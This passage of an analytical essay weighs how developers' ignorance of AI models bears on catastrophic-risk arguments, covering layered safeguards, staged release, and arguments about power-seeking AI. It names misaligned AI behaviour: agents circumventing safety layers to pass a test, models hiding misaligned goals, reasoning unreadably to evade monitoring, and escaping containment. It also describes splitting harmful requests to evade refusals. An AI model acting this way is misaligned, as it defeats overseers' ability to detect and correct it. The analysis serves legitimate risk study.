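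A more precise risk calculation still can't account for a hazard that was left out of it, so the NRC guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action among its ways of dealing with incompleteness. Nuclear regulation also relies on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection in case one fails. For example, a containment building is designed to hold in radioactive material whatever caused the accident, so its engineers didn't need to foresee every cause.

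#### Layers and margins

AI developers can copy this layered approach by isolating a model during tests, restricting who uses it, monitoring what it does, and keeping the ability to shut it down. Like a containment building, these measures can protect against accidents whose causes nobody predicted.

But layers give much less protection if one event can defeat several of them. Suppose there are three layers, and each fails one time in 100. All three fail together only one time in a million if their failures are independent, but about one time in 1,000 if one event in 1,000 defeats them all. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the electricity grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. A capable AI system might be worse than a tsunami in this respect, because it can look for ways around each layer, as OpenAI's agents did.

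Deciding what the layers should contain is also harder for AI. The worst nuclear accidents are dangerous mainly because they release radioactive material, so engineers can put barriers around it. AI catastrophes have no single ingredient like this. They all involve something that a model writes or does, but a filter can't block output that nobody knows is harmful. Layers that limit *all* of a model's output, such as disconnecting it from the internet or shutting it down, don't have this weakness, but they stop the model from being useful.

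Safety margins transfer less well. An engineer who isn't sure how much pressure a vessel will face can build it to withstand twice the expected amount, but has to know that pressure is the hazard. The European code likewise asks for a margin on each risk a company has identified, to allow for tests that didn't bring out a model's full ability, safeguards that fail and later improvements to the model. Such a margin gives some protection against unforeseen routes to harm within a listed domain, but a company can't leave a margin below a threshold in a domain it has never thought of.

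Nuclear engineers can also learn from decades of operating experience, including accidents and near misses. Companies replace leading AI models after only a few months, and a record of harm from one model may be a poor guide to how the next one will cause harm.

#### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can limit the harm from an unlisted hazard by releasing a model gradually. The European code suggests starting with vetted users, without making the weights available for download, and widening access as monitoring results come in. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations.

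How well this works depends on the kind of hazard. If a model occasionally does something harmful by accident, a small group of early users may discover it. Suppose the problem affects one conversation in 100,000, and 10,000 early users each have ten conversations a day. They would run into it about once a day, which is enough for the developer to notice if people report it. If it had released the same model to 100 million people at once, there would be about 10,000 cases a day.

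Good behaviour by vetted users is weak evidence of how others might deliberately misuse a model. Delaying wider release still helps, because it keeps most attackers away from the model while red teams and outside evaluators search for hazards and other people prepare. Network defenders, for example, could use the new model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before most attackers have access to it.

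Staged release doesn't help with hazards that arise before the first stage, as the attack on Hugging Face did. It also doesn't help once the weights are public, so the search for hazards in an open model has to succeed before release.

Monitoring has similar limits. It works well for harms that start small, as sycophancy did, because someone can notice and respond before they grow, but it works badly if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe. The nuclear industry can rely on corrective action partly because most equipment failures don't cause a meltdown. People disagree about whether AI hazards will give similar warning.

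#### Banning a purpose instead of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons even if they aren't on its schedules of named chemicals. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed in secret, weren't on the schedules when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the treaty already banned their use as weapons. Its members agreed to add them to the schedules only in 2019.

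An AI company can forbid its customers to use a model for mass harm by any method, and can train the model to refuse such requests whether or not the method is on a list. The model might then refuse a plan that its developers never imagined, if it identified the plan's purpose. This would protect against some unlisted hazards with little extra work.

The Novichok case also shows the weakness of a ban without a list. The treaty's routine inspections and declarations mostly concern scheduled chemicals, because inspectors need to know what to look for. The agents were illegal, but these checks weren't designed to find them, and the ban didn't prevent the attack. Similarly, a rule against mass harm prohibits some uses of a model but doesn't specify what to test.

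Attackers can also hide their purpose by splitting a plan into twenty innocent questions and asking them from different accounts, so that the model never receives a harmful request to refuse. And a ban on harmful purposes doesn't cover harm that nobody intends. The biologists who hoped to build a mirror cell meant well, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test.

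## How much ignorance does the case for catastrophic risk rely on?

The case for catastrophic risk relies mainly on ignorance of what a model will try to do. None of the main arguments depends on the lack of a full inventory of what a model knows, and the argument that competition leads developers to accept known dangers doesn't depend on any ignorance. Few of the arguments depend on hidden capabilities, but a hidden capability could determine whether people survive a mistake about a model's aims.

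### Four things a developer may not know

The complaint that developers don't know what they have built can mean four things. In the clinic with the pharmacology model, they would look like this:

- *No inventory.* The managers can't list everything the model has learned.
- *Uncertain threshold.* They don't know whether the model plans difficult drug regimens well enough to have passed the threshold they set.
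- *Unlisted capability.* They don't know that the model can work out people's illnesses from their medicines, because nobody thought to test for it.
- *Unknown propensity.* They don't know whether the model will offer regimens to unqualified people, or how it will behave when it isn't being watched.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability separately from the chance of failing to detect one.

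We can find out which kinds of ignorance an argument relies on by removing them one at a time. Suppose a perfectly reliable adviser answers every question of one kind, such as what the model will try to do, and the developer can act on the answers. The argument relies on that kind of ignorance if and only if one of its premises then becomes false or describes something the developer can easily prevent.

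The adviser may also report that a model has passed a threshold. That finding strengthens an argument about misuse, because the danger was already present but unknown.

### Someone uses a model to make a weapon

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes how someone with modest resources might use a model to obtain a known biological weapon. The argument has four premises:

1. Some individuals or small groups want to commit mass murder but lack the expertise to make such a weapon.
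2. A model can supply enough of that expertise.
3. They can get the model's help despite its developer's safeguards.
4. The attack could be catastrophic, and other defences won't reliably stop it.

The first premise has some historical support, since terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, although rarely and with limited casualties. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though that doesn't mean any of the people involved wanted to cause a pandemic.

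An Anthropic trial bears on the second premise. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as much, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

In February Anthropic said it was still significantly uncertain how dangerous Opus 4 and its successors were. It didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagreed about how important tacit knowledge was, meaning the practical skill of turning theory into laboratory work. The tests also used safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

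According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, Anthropic now treats several models as past its threshold for known weapons. If the adviser confirmed that these models can give attackers significant help, the second premise would be true and the argument stronger.

A complete inventory would change little here, because it would show that the model contains a lot of information about virology, which Anthropic already knows. The argument also doesn't depend on an unlisted capability, since biological weapons are on the list.

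Knowing the model's propensities would help more, because the third premise depends partly on which requests the model will answer. If Anthropic knew every wording that got past its safeguards, it could block them all, and attackers would have to steal the weights or misuse a trusted customer's access.

But some safeguards would fail even if developers knew everything about the model. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

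#### Weapons that don't exist yet

The argument about *novel* weapons depends more on not knowing whether a model has passed a threshold. A well-resourced group would have to try to design a weapon more dangerous than any before it, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still prioritizes the threat because the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19.

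The tests in Anthropic's February report gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. But in a trial where experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the level of danger it was testing for. It also said it hadn't yet worked out in detail what kind of AI help would matter most.

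By July, Anthropic had a more specific threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. MCNAIR nevertheless urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments. If a perfect test showed that a model couldn't replace such a specialist, the argument would fail for that model.

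### An AI system seeks power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, outperform people at important tasks, and understand what they could do with more power. He gives each premise a probability by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
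2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

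The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Knowing what the systems would try to do would weaken the third and fourth premises most. A developer who knew exactly when a system would seek power could train it further, keep it away from those situations or decline to deploy it. If this knowledge halved both probabilities, the overall probability would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. It might not fall to zero, because a developer could knowingly deploy a risky system to make money or keep up with a rival.

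The fifth premise partly depends on what the systems can do. If people knew about every dangerous ability in advance, including unlisted ones, they would have a better chance of stopping a system before it gained too much power.

The lack of a full inventory matters less to the argument. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of understanding AI systems as one reason that making them safe could be unusually hard. This supports his third premise, but the premise could be true even if developers had a complete list of the facts a system had learned.

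#### Where the wrong aims might come from

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann explain how training could produce such aims in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers reward a model for behaviour that people approve of, but people make mistakes.
2. As the model learns more about its own situation, it finds ways to exploit those mistakes without getting caught.
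3. It also learns goals that carry over to new situations, and some of them conflict with what its developers want.
4. Power would help it achieve many of these goals, so it seeks power and behaves well in the meantime.

Suppose a company trains a model to manage warehouses and rewards it when supervisors approve its reports. The model might learn to run warehouses well or to produce reports that supervisors like. During training these mostly lead to the same behaviour, so the company can't tell from the rewards which one the model has learned. They might lead to different behaviour later, when the model can alter the stock records.

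Researchers have seen a simple version of this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. They trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and it learned to run to the end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists the result as relevant evidence but notes that extending it from narrow systems to large language models is contested.

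The second and fourth steps depend heavily on ignorance of propensity. If developers could see that the warehouse model's goal was approval for its reports rather than well-run warehouses, its good behaviour wouldn't mislead them, though they might still not know how to train it to have the right goal.

An inventory of facts wouldn't help much in telling which goal the warehouse model has. Under either goal, the model needs to know how warehouses work and what supervisors like, so its list of facts could be the same.

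### Systems that people grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the goals those systems end up with. Barrett and colleagues break one interpretation of the book's argument into four claims, all of which have to be true:

1. *Reachable.* Current techniques can produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
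2. *Unaligned.* Developers can't specify or inspect the goals a system learns. A system will seek power because power helps with most goals, and unless it specifically values human survival, indifference is enough to make it lethal.
3. *Overpowers.* A misaligned superintelligence can gain a decisive advantage over humanity and escape attempts to contain it.
4. *Irreversible.* The system hides its misalignment until people have lost control, and humanity doesn't get a second attempt.

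Two important parts of this argument are that developers can't inspect a system's goals and that the system can hide its misalignment. Neither would be true if developers knew what the system would try to do. They still might not be able to specify better goals, but they would know not to build it.

Knowing what the model could do would help less. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent still loses, even after learning exactly how strong that opponent is. But knowing about an unlisted way out of containment might let people close it.

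The lack of a full inventory comes closest to being a premise in the case for catastrophic risk. Barrett and colleagues assume in their argument that nobody can inspect or list the complete set of goals a system has learned. They call this a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough for the purpose, as when a physicist treats a planet as a single point. They make the assumption because researchers don't yet have the methods to look inside models and because behavioural tests would be inadequate. They add that it probably needs more theoretical support before anyone can be highly confident that it will apply to future systems.

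But that would be an inventory of goals, and a list of what a system knows wouldn't reveal them.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence. Their draft also bans work that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. The breadth of the ban therefore relies on this ignorance, although the argument that superintelligence would be fatal doesn't. If governments knew where the threshold was, they could allow more research below it. Barrett and colleagues note that the case for the treaty also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries need it now. They think the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the claim that superintelligence would be fatal.

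### Why the missing inventory still seems important

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of AI come from the difficulty of seeing inside these systems. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Because researchers can't catch a model planning to deceive them, they have to rely on theoretical arguments about whether it might, which some people find convincing and others don't.

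He thinks better methods could also help prevent misuse, by letting developers find out what dangerous knowledge a model has and perhaps block every attempt to get around its safeguards. This is about as close as he comes to asking for an inventory, and that inventory would only need to cover dangerous knowledge.

Amodei's main goal is a check for problems, and he wanted interpretability to detect most of them reliably by 2027. He describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Developers might be able to detect deception without listing everything a model knows, just as a doctor can find a tumour with a scan without listing every cell in the patient's body.

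The lack of a full inventory is therefore evidence of a more general problem. If researchers can't tell what a model has learned about lithium, they probably also can't tell whether it will deceive them when it has the chance. This inference isn't certain, because deception might be easier to detect inside a model than a fact about lithium. Or researchers might one day extract nearly every fact from a model and still not know its aims.

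So the lack of a full list of what an AI model knows does not by itself show that the model is dangerous. It matters to these arguments mainly if it suggests that developers are also ignorant of the model's aims or dangerous abilities.

### When developers know the risk and accept it

Competition could lead to catastrophe even if developers understood their models perfectly. The argument runs:

1. The total risk depends on what all developers do.
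2. A developer that stops alone loses money and influence but removes only part of the risk.
3. Each developer may therefore continue at a level of risk that it would reject if the others would stop too.
4. The accepted risks add up, or one of them leads to catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%. If one company stops, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, even if all ten would prefer that everyone stopped.

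Anthropic's policy has changed partly for this reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 revision, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

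Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, and calls this a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

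In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company promises to delay in two situations involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures before going ahead.

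Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't committed to it. It also has a procedure for accepting a risk it knows about. When the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic may decide to continue largely because other companies' models would pose much of that risk anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the risk report.

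Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but every company can believe it is the careful one. Anthropic also acknowledges in its February report that it may speed up its competitors, for example by showing investors that AI is profitable. It says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI development increases or reduces the overall risk.

Developers may also accept a known risk for reasons other than competition. As of February, Anthropic hadn't extended its strongest filters to every use that might help with novel weapons, partly because doing so could obstruct valuable research in the life sciences. It said it wasn't clear whether the benefits of any way of making the risk very low would outweigh the harm to society.

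Ignorance can make competition worse. If everyone knew that the next model would cause a catastrophe, governments could agree to stop it much more easily. Collman and colleagues add that competition can also cause ignorance, because an honest estimate of the total risk might frighten investors and lead policymakers to intervene. But the argument still holds if every developer knows the risk and would rather take it than fall behind.

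### What happens when each kind of ignorance goes away

Here is the result for each argument:

| Argument | With a full inventory | With every threshold settled | With every unlisted capability known | With every propensity known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | No premise fails | No premise fails if the model has passed | No premise fails | Getting past safeguards becomes much harder |
| Novel weapons | No premise fails | The model's help fails as a premise if it is below the threshold | No premise fails | Getting past safeguards becomes much harder |
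| Carlsmith | No premise fails | No premise fails | Permanent disempowerment becomes less likely | Harmful deployment becomes much less likely |
| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | No premise fails | No premise fails, but developers know when to expect deception | No premise fails | The model can't hide its aims |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No premise fails | No premise fails, but the treaty could be narrower | Escape becomes less likely | Developers can inspect goals and get a warning |
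| Competition | No premise fails | No premise fails | No premise fails | No premise fails |

The table assumes that developers have put their thresholds in the right place, which is doubtful. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate that work fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it automated all of it. A developer could therefore be right that a model is below the threshold and still underestimate the danger.

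### A hidden capability can defeat the safeguards

The table also treats each kind of ignorance separately, which probably makes unlisted capabilities look less important than they are. If a model has harmful aims, people's survival depends on whether its safeguards hold, and developers build those around what they believe the model can do.

Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company depended on limits to the model's abilities. Anthropic looked for dangerous goals and found none, but that is reassuring only if the model couldn't have deceived the people looking. Anthropic therefore also argued that its models were poor at subtle deception and at reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 solved about half of the mathematics problems that would take a person around three minutes.

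If the model could plan at length without leaving a readable record, Anthropic would have weaker evidence about the model's goals and would be less likely to catch it through monitoring. A single mistake about what the model can do would therefore undermine both the evidence and the monitoring. Anthropic already knows of this danger and tests for hidden reasoning, but an ability that nobody has thought of could undermine both in the same way.

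A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has harmful aims, and let h be the chance that it also has a hidden capability its safeguards don't cover. The safeguards fail with probability a if there is no such capability and b if there is. The chance that they fail is then

(1 − h) × a + h × b.

If h is 10%, a is 1% and b is 50%, the chance of failure is 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%. The 10% chance that the model has a capability the developer doesn't know about makes failure almost six times as likely, since the chance of failure would otherwise be 1%.

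This is the strongest argument for taking unlisted capabilities seriously, even for someone who worries mostly about a model's aims. But it doesn't justify a knowledge inventory, because a list of facts might not reveal the hidden capability.

### How much understanding is enough?

Barrett and colleagues ask how much a person must understand before deciding whether to deploy an AI system. They don't demand complete knowledge, and they say that how much understanding is enough depends on the decision. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, they describe understanding as a connected body of information that is based on facts and lets someone reason about the subject.

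They propose that the decision-maker should understand the decision, how people have framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that it is safe. The decision-maker should be able to explain and reason about each, make predictions, and challenge and revise the argument. In one test, the decision-maker imagines that in six months their choice has turned out to be unsafe and describes what they misjudged. The decision-maker must also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

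Barrett and colleagues tried this with an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a Google AI model. Four people worked on it for 12 weeks. They couldn't justify general use, so they limited the model to writing code and added ways to monitor it and shut it down. Eventually they changed the decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. They reached that decision without knowing everything the model had learned.

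The trial was small and did not use the tests to assess a real decision-maker. So the method seems useful for finding gaps in an argument, but nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions.

They also applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is much harder to assess. Engineers can test an existing machine directly and judge a new type of aircraft by comparing it with earlier ones. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can judge only the quality of the arguments about it. Barrett and colleagues suspected that answering every serious objection to Yudkowsky and Soares would be difficult.

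That doesn't mean it is safe to continue. Barrett and colleagues point out that rejecting the treaty could lead to extinction if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Signing it unnecessarily could deprive countries of economic, scientific and medical benefits, but they could later withdraw. Barrett and colleagues suggest handling unfamiliar systems, where possible, in ways that increase understanding, such as deploying them gradually. This works best when people have a chance to correct mistakes, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would not give them one.

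Barrett and colleagues also suggest that if people cannot understand very advanced AI, knowing this might itself be useful. If nobody can predict what a system will try to do, that is important to know when deciding whether to build it.

### How the answer depends on the unlisted hazards

The removal test shows which premises depend on ignorance, but not how much of the total risk comes from each kind. That depends on probabilities nobody can measure well. Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe and at most one of them can happen, so their probabilities add up. All the numbers in this table are invented:

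| Route | Lower estimate for unlisted hazards | Higher estimate for unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A listed capability that testers missed | 2% | 2% |
| An unlisted hazard | 1% | 10% |
| A risk that developers know about and accept | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 8% | 17% |

A model's unknown aims don't have a separate row because they could contribute to any of these routes.

With the lower estimate, finding and closing every unlisted route reduces the total risk from 8% to 7%. Developers would do better to improve their tests, which could remove up to two percentage points, or to stop accepting known risks, which could remove five. With the higher estimate, closing the unlisted routes reduces the total risk from 17% to 7%, a larger reduction than removing the other two risks together would achieve.

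The example also assumes that closing one route leaves the others unchanged. An attacker or a capable AI system might switch to another route. Collman and colleagues warn that covering 99% of possible attacks might stop only 1% of attempts by an opponent that looks for gaps. In that case, dealing with the listed hazards would leave much more danger from the unlisted ones than the table suggests.

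A few years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates. If each estimate covers ten years and the risk is spread evenly over them, the chance of no catastrophe from an unlisted hazard in the first three years is 99.7% under the lower estimate and 97% under the higher one. Three years without such a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.03.
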